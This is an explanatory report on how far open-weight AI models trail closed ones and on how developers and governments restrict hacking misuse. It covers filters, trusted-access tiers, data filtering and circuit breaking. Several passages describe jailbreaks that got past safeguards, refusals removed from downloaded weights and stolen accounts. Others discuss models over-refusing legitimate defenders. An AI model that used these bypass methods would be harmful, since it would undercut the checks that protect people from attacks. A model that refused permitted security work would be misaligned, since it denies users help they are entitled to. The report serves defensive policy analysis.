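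Publishing weights also has nonfinancial benefits. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers first published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley. *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* adds that publishing helps them attract academic researchers, who can keep discussing their work openly. The Chinese government also supports the practice, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly committed the country's AI industry to open source.

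The reasons to publish a model's weights may weaken as a developer catches up. Publishing brings attention to an unknown company, but a developer gives up more by publishing once it could charge frontier prices for its model. Qwen4-Max fits that pattern, but Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't, since Moonshot published the best open-weight model yet in the same month.

One company's decision about whether to release a model's weights can change the lag by months. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, and Ergo, the next best in Raschka's comparison, was 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights private, the lag could have been 84 days longer, or somewhat less if a model outside the comparison was better than Ergo.

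### Anthropic gives up six weeks

A leading developer can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected halting AI development but argued that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

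*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He noted that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so it can start in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

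Another step has a larger effect in the same model. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

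Lifland's figures are about when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how far open-weight models trail. The lag probably won't shrink by the full six weeks. If it did, the loss could be serious, because six weeks (42 days) is about two-thirds of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release. But if OpenAI reaches the next level of capability on schedule, Anthropic's delay has no effect on the lag. Developers who distil Claude would also have to wait longer for the new model.

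The time could even protect the lead, because better security makes it less likely that a thief will copy a closed model's weights and gain its full capability at once. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

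### Observations that would tell the forecasts apart

The forecasts imply different results for 2027. The thresholds below come from the figures already given and are only approximate.

| What to watch | Shrinking lead | Constant lag | Widening lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of record-setting open-weight models on release day, by Raschka's method | Repeatedly below 60 days | Mostly 60 to 130 days | Repeatedly above 130 days |
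| Time to match the first closed model with a new kind of ability | About 2.5 months | 4 to 9 months | More than 9 months |
| Lag on private benchmarks and long simulated attacks | Falls to the level of public tests | Stays some months longer than on public tests | Grows, perhaps before public tests show it |
| Leaders' computing compared with that of open-weight developers | Well below ten times | About ten times | Twenty times or more |

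Release-day lags vary so much that it would take at least three or four record-setting models in a row to show a change. To avoid the problem with SemiAnalysis's eras, observers should name the closed model and the benchmarks before an open-weight model catches up. They could use Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 on the Progress Index for overall capability and, for hacking, the hardest of AISI's three new ranges, which GPT-6 Astra has completed and Kimi K3.1 Pro has not.

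A longer lag could also mean that developers have stopped publishing their best models, so observers should track closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max as well. If those models keep pace with the best American models while open-weight models fall behind, their developers can still match the leaders, and any one of them could end the longer lag by publishing its model's weights.

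## Restricting a sensitive use on a hosted model

While a model stays closed, its developer can restrict its use for hacking through training, filters, tool limits, account checks, monitoring and bans, or by withdrawing the model. All of these measures also hinder some legitimate users, because attackers and defenders need much of the same help.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so someone who plainly asks for a tool to steal passwords is usually refused. But the model's response is based only on the text it is given, so it may also refuse an administrator who is testing her own network, and an attacker can pose as one.

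Filters work separately from the main model, so a developer can improve them without retraining it. Many are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released publicly on 9 June 2026. These classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

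With a larger margin, a filter can wrongly block many more legitimate requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 100,000 requests about security, of which 100 are malicious. A loose filter catches 90 of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or 999. A strict filter catches 99 and wrongly blocks 5%, or 4,995. The strict filter stops nine more malicious requests but also blocks 3,996 more legitimate ones, about 444 for each additional malicious request stopped. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one malicious request could do.

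According to early figures from Anthropic, a classifier intervenes in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* objects that this average means little to people whose work triggers the classifiers. If one session in fifty were security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of those sessions, the overall rate would be only 2%.

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the service tells the user and passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic at first hid one set of limits, on requests about developing frontier language models. After complaints, it told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make those limits visible. Hidden limits are harder for an attacker to probe, but legitimate users can't appeal a restriction they don't know about, and may blame the model for a poor answer.

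### Tool limits, account checks and monitoring

A model whose tools can't reach the internet can't attack anything on it, even if the model writes working attack code. OpenAI's first code interpreter had this limit, which also kept honest users from downloading anything they needed. Most tools now run on customers' machines, where the provider has less control. In August 2026, OpenAI urged customers in its security programme to stop giving Codex full access to their computers and recommended a mode that reviews any action needing extra permissions before it runs.

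Identity checks let a developer treat an administrator and an attacker differently. They deter people who don't want to give their name, but they also exclude legitimate researchers who can't prove what they do or prefer to stay anonymous.

Monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't evident from any single message, though often only after some of it has succeeded. It also requires keeping records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study bypasses, and acknowledges that this is a real drawback with customers. The drawback is presumably greatest for those who handle confidential material.

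If monitoring finds misuse, the developer can ban the account, but the user can open another, as distillers have done. Bans work better when identity checks make it hard to open a new account.

### Trusted Access for Cyber in May 2026

OpenAI combines most of these controls in Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes its safeguards for verified defenders. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels in the programme.

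| Level | Safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Standard | General use, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Filters block less for verified defenders | Reviewing code, ranking reported flaws, analysing malware, checking fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | The model refuses least; OpenAI verifies users more strictly and adds account controls | Simulated attacks on systems the user is authorised to test |

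Suppose a company has fixed a published flaw in its web software. To test the fix, its security team asks GPT-5.5 for a program that exploits the flaw. At the default access level, either a filter flags the conversation or the model declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the model writes the program, along with a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on.

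The team then asks to run the program against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and offers to check whether the company's systems use an affected version. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack on the live site and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI's post shows the first request only at the lower two levels and the second only at the upper two.

In OpenAI's example, the second request includes the website's address but no evidence of who owns it, so protection at the highest level depends heavily on checking the customer beforehand and monitoring the account afterwards. OpenAI says its safeguards still block malicious activity such as stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems, but this requires some way to determine whose system it is.

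A stolen account would be valuable, so from 1 June individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger login protection. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing. According to OpenAI's help page, staff review each application, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Approved customers may not resell their access or build it into products for others. If a clearly defensive request is blocked, the user can send support the error message, the time and a short description of the task.

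### From three levels to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI reorganised the programme on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models at the time. Approved users now get one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters on security requests. Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber. Since 1 September, individual users of either tier have needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms their identity at login.

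OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced security requests that each model completed in an internal test.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, default | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so on this test nearly all the refusals came from the model's training. An approved defender who needs this kind of help gains almost nothing from Blue. The test didn't cover routine defensive work, where the filters probably matter more, or measure how hard the trained refusals are to get around.

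A model can complete a request without answering it well. On ExploitBench, which tests building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit on steps. OpenAI had also said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and wasn't meant to be much more capable.

The next model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, was also much more skilled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI raised its danger rating from High to Critical and gave the model first to a select group within Daybreak Red, with plans to extend access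 to all Red customers. Approving the wrong person can do more harm when the restricted model is more capable.

### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's pause

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but at first gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and describes the aim as giving defenders a head start. The programme started with nearly 50 partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company later invited about 150 more.

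Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Under OpenAI's system in May, everyone could use GPT-5.5 for ordinary work, and only some security tasks required approval. Under Glasswing, people outside the programme couldn't use Mythos Preview at all. They had no filter to bypass, but they also lost access to everything else the model could do. In June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach by releasing one underlying model as two products. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards.

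Access to the model protects people only once someone fixes the flaws it finds. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws such models find. Many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches.

Offering a filtered version to the public works only if the developer trusts the filters. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He explained that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The release pause is separate from the six-week delay in training,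 and Amodei gave no start or end date for it. In August, OpenAI had similarly delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests.

Pausing the release of a new model prevents outsiders from misusing or distilling it, but also delays access for customers with ordinary uses, such as spreadsheet work. Trusted access can let defenders use the model during the pause. Everyone else can be left waiting for the whole model because the filters for one sensitive use are weak.

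### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order, issued under export-control rules, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the models' release. It covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

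Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so that same day it announced it was removing both models for everyone. The order didn't cover American customers, but they lost access too, as did the defenders in Glasswing. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. This suggests that the shutdown denied attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

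Restoring access took longer than removing it. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

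Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours but may not be able to withdraw it from only one group. To obey a similar order without cutting off everyone, a company would need to know its users' nationalities in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. These checks would let most American users keep access in a future shutdown, but would require collecting identity documents or similar proof from a very large number of people; Anthropic said its model had reached hundreds of millions.

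### Bypassed filters

Anthropic expects people to keep finding bypasses, or jailbreaks, and suspects that no developer can yet prevent them all. Most are narrow and unblock one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviours, and as of 30 June nobody had found one for Fable 5.

The June dispute was largely about how serious a narrow bypass is, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic has since started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

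- how much it lets the attacker do beyond what other tools already allow
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The first score also depends on what open-weight models can do. A bypass that unlocks something no downloadable model can do is serious, but it scores lower once an open-weight model can do the same thing. A developer using this scale would therefore have to repeat the comparison after every strong open-weight release.

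### Who gets approved, and who uses the account

Trusted access can leave out the people who maintain widely used software. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) argues that vetting protects companies that can afford the compliance work, but not the open-source projects they rely on, which have no budget for it. If an attacker later gets an equivalent model, their maintainers will have to defend against it without having had early access.

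OpenAI has taken some steps against this. Individuals can apply, selected maintainers of critical projects can get conditional access to its security tools, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which a large vendor can demonstrate more easily than a volunteer with one small library. The ban on building trusted access into products also affects small organisations, because they often buy their security from someone else.

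Approved accounts can also be stolen or resold. According to a headline carried by Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos, though an aggregator's headline is weak evidence. A stolen GPT-5.6-Cyber account would give its new user a model that completes 95% of advanced requests without a jailbreak.

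Each kind of failure would leave different traces in a developer's records:

| Failure | Refusal rates | Appeals | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters block defenders | High among security users, even if low overall | Many, and staff overturn a large share | Few; the harm is slower defensive work |
| Vetting favours large organisations | Normal, because rejected applicants never reach the model | Rejections fall mostly on individuals and small projects | Attacks on software whose maintainers had no access |
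| Attackers bypass filters | Little change, since the model answers the bypassing requests | None | Findings by outside testers, or attacks traced to the model |
| Someone resells or steals an account | Normal for that level of access | Perhaps a complaint from the real owner | Logins from new places, or work outside the approved scope |

A low refusal rate could mean that the filters are precise or that attackers are getting past them. To let outsiders judge its restriction, a developer would have to publish refusal rates for verified security users separately, along with how many applications and appeals it rejects and from whom. OpenAI's completion rates are a start, but they come from test requests and don't show how often the company refuses real customers.

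### Whether strict limits push people to open-weight models

Critics of strict limits argue that someone who keeps getting refused will download a model that doesn't refuse. The developer then loses a customer and can no longer see what that person does.

The evidence for this is indirect. Defenders were clearly frustrated, since OpenAI says it built GPT-5.6-Cyber partly in response to researchers who kept getting refusals. The popularity of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter in July is weak evidence either way, because they are much cheaper and the rankings don't show why anyone chose them. A defender who gets a refusal can also apply for trusted access or try another closed model.

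The June shutdown offers a better test, because nobody could use Fable 5 for 19 days, even for legitimate purposes. Hosting companies could compare the amount of security work done on open-weight models before, during and after the shutdown. A rise that faded in July would suggest that people switch when they lose access. The comparison would miss people who run models on their own machines, and a full shutdown is harsher than occasional refusals.

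The restriction may achieve its purpose even if people switch to open-weight models. An attacker who switches gets hacking ability some four to seven months behind the frontier, and that delay is what the restriction is for. A defender who switches falls behind by the same amount, which benefits no one. The objection that people will switch is strongest when the developer blocks something that open-weight models already do well, as may be the case with the classifier Anthropic added in June. The classifier makes Fable 5 worse at ordinary debugging, and anyone it stops from getting the disputed demonstration could have got the same one from Kimi K2.7.

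## Restricting use after the weights are public

AISI points out that once a model's weights are public, its developer can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, ban anyone from using them, update their safeguards or recall them. Releasing a safer version later doesn't help much, because attackers can keep using the old one.

Anything that limits misuse of a downloaded copy therefore has to be in the weights already.

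### What GLM-5.2 refused

Most developers at least train a model to refuse dangerous requests. CAISI tested how well this worked in GLM-5.2 by running the model on its own servers without extra filters, as someone who downloads the weights would.

CAISI first sent GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests about hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They covered planning attacks, writing attack code, sabotage and evading common defences. The model refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI tried again with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

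GLM-5.2 then worked as an agent on ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench. It could send up to 300 messages per task, and it never refused.

The difference probably comes from how the requests describe their purpose. The ExploitBench tasks don't mention harmful intent, and defenders also build attacks, for example to check a fix. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't overtly malicious. An attacker can therefore get that help by not stating the harmful purpose.

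According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, GLM-5.2 attempted every hacking and dual-use biology task set by SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Opus 4.7 would presumably also have refused a defender who asked for help with the same tasks.

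In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

All these tests left the model's refusals in place. People who have the weights can remove the refusals, often easily, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. Some attackers may not need to remove them. Martin reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, even though AISI had not modified or jailbroken it, and that each successful attack cost about $42.

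Making an open-weight model refuse more requests would mostly burden honest users, because they are more likely to leave the model as it is, while a determined attacker would remove the refusals. Stricter refusals would still stop some people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, instead of training the model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left one model's training data unfiltered and removed documents about dangerous biology from the data for the others.

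Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the dangerous topics. Nearly 92% of the main training documents passed this check. A small classifier then identified which of the rest to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the main training documents.

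To see what the models had learned, the researchers asked them about harmless facts closely related to dangerous ones. They first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, when random guessing would score 25%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that didn't show them all the choices together, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

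The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best earlier safeguards. No comparable study had tried as much training, but it took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. A well-funded attacker could train for much longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models would still resist.

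Filtering failed when the models didn't have to rely on memory. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions that each came with the abstract of a biology paper containing the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues expect this to add little danger, since a person could use the same search tool without a model. That is a good argument about looking up a fact, but it is weaker when the agent can also carry out the many steps that follow, as it can in hacking.

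The same property could be useful in a hosted model. The developer could filter the training data and then give only trusted users a database with the missing knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering for hacking

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by filtering its training material. During training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

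It measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice, with the program's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

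| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (the released model) | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. But the filtered model still scored 48 points above Kimi K3, compared with 57 for the unfiltered model, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Attackers could also recover some of the loss by making more attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a fourth attempt would raise the filtered model's score to 89%. The real gain would be smaller, because some tasks are probably too hard for the model however often it tries.

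The model remained good at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did not aim to make Kimi K3.1 Pro bad at hacking. Moonshot says the model is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's own test, the filtering also kept the model from overtaking DeepSeek's.

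But the comparison with closed models leaves out their safeguards. The default version of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, completed almost none of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's test. An open-weight model of equal ability would give everyone the help that OpenAI reserves for approved users. Even the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model, on AISI's cyber ranges.

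### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

The two results may differ partly because of when the filtering began. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever security knowledge Kimi K3 already contained. An earlier and stricter filter might have kept out more of that knowledge.

How well filtering training data works also depends on the subject. A fact about how a particular virus spreads appears in a limited number of documents, which tend to share unusual words that a blocklist can catch. A model that wasn't trained on the fact can't easily infer it, because discovering it took laboratory work.

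Hacking relies much more on general programming skill. Suppose a program sets aside space for 100 characters, then copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. A model that understands how programs use memory can see that longer input will overwrite whatever is stored next. Fixing the bug and exploiting it both require this understanding, so a filter that removed it would make the model worse at programming.

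Hacking also takes specialist knowledge, such as techniques for turning a crash into control of a program. A filter can remove texts about these, which may be how Kimi K3.1 Pro lost its 9.5 points. But many of these techniques are public, so an agent with a search tool can look them up. A model can also learn to hack by trial and error, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, whereas checking an answer in biology often takes a laboratory. Someone with enough computing power and suitable practice tasks could therefore train hacking skills back into a filtered model.

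### Training that resists modification

Some researchers have tried to make a dangerous ability hard to recover instead of keeping the model from learning it. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of these methods, trains the model so that its internal signals for dangerous text are scrambled and it can't use the information, while its signals for harmless text stay the same.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of further training or fewer have consistently been enough to undo these methods. Two studies by other researchers found that one method, TAR, resisted further training poorly and also made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

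In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection without meaning to. The same training did not give the filtered models the knowledge that had been kept out of their training data.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance*, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides an ability, and that a little more training on a relevant task can restore it. There is much less to restore in a model that never learned the material.

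Circuit breaking helps with filtering's main weakness. Models with both protections did badly on the biology questions even when the researchers supplied an abstract containing the answer. But none of the models withstood an attack that combined further training with the abstracts.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about dangerous biology. Combined with filtering, this gave no clear extra protection and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

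### Testing the worst case before release

People can modify an open-weight model, so testing only its original form underestimates the danger. Before releasing a model, a developer can modify it as an attacker would and see how dangerous it can become.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High danger level in both fields. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Including a browser was sensible because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well when given the right passage.

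Such a test can miss what someone might achieve with better training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German technology site, notes that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from later training. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3, which it presented on 14 August, scored 54.4%. Few outsiders could have matched that gain, because they would have needed comparable training tasks, computing and expertise. But a June test that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have missed more than half of the score Z.ai reached with the same base model by August.

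The results also become outdated. Over time, attackers get better harnesses and stronger models whose outputs they can train on. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin between the worst case it finds and the level it considers too dangerous. A model that barely passes on release day may not be safe a year later, and the developer won't be able to withdraw it.

CAISI and AISI didn't go as far as OpenAI did when they tested open-weight models in July.

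### Delaying the weights of GLM-5.3

Z.ai said it delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, to 28 August 2026, to strengthen the safeguards because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. KIberblick reports that the documentation released with the weights also describes the model's hacking skills as developing faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of an attack.

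*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Developers can also have commercial reasons to wait, since nobody else can sell access to the model until the weights are out. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service 12 days before it published the weights, so a short wait isn't in itself evidence of caution.

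KIberblick thought outsiders couldn't judge what the two weeks had achieved. Z.ai listed three protections: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without the screening and monitoring.

The trained refusals seem to have been weak. In late September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. There is no comparable test from before the delay, so the safeguards may have improved and still been poor.

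Delaying the release of the weights can help even if the model doesn't change. Outsiders can test the hosted version, and defenders can use it to look for flaws before attackers have a copy. Two weeks is a short time for defenders to do this, since partners in Project Glasswing had months and still found flaws faster than people could patch them. Tests of a hosted version also can't show how the model behaves after someone modifies the weights.

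### What each measure stops, and what it costs

None of the protections a developer can build into the weights has worked well at stopping people from using a model for hacking. Refusals are easy to remove, and filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro able to solve four-fifths of Moonshot's test. If a developer's worst-case test shows that a model is too dangerous, the dependable options are to delay publishing the weights or not publish them.

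Both options have drawbacks for honest users. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their work and rely on them not to change. Defenders use them too. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. KIberblick mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in their own software. No provider could have blocked that work on a downloaded model, but a model with less hacking skill would have been less useful for it.

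| Measure | What it stops | For how long | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Openly malicious requests to an unmodified model | Until someone removes them | The model may refuse defensive work |
| Filtering out specialist facts | Answers from memory, but not the use of facts that a person or search tool supplies | At least 10,000 steps of retraining in the biology experiment | Researchers in the field get less help; tests found no clear loss elsewhere |
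| Filtering out hacking material | A small share of attacks: Kimi K3.1 Pro's failures rose from 9.5% to 19% | Unknown; more attempts or further training could reverse some of it | Less help with security work; coding stayed strong |
| Training that resists modification | Some attempts to draw out dangerous knowledge | Often a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer | Some methods make the model worse at unrelated tasks |
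| Worst-case testing | Nothing directly, but it can persuade a developer not to publish | The result becomes outdated as attackers' methods improve | None, unless the developer delays or cancels the release |
| Delaying the weights | All use outside the developer's own service | Two weeks for GLM-5.3 | Users wait longer to run or adapt the model privately |

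## Controlling tool services, hosting, chips and model releases

Some controls don't depend on the model's developer. A company that sells a tool can turn customers away, a cloud company can refuse to host a model, and a government can restrict chips or set rules for model releases. How well each control works depends largely on whether a capable user could do without the tool, hosting, chips or model it restricts.

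### DNA synthesis and hacking tools

Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus from a design needs DNA, and most laboratories order it from specialist companies. A careful company compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If the sequence matches one, the company's staff ask what the DNA is for and can refuse to make it. This screening works equally well whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

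Rules for screening DNA orders are patchy. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen both orders and customers, but privately funded buyers could go elsewhere. The framework at first covered sequences of 200 letters or more, and the minimum was to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework, which left that timetable uncertain. Britain's October 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

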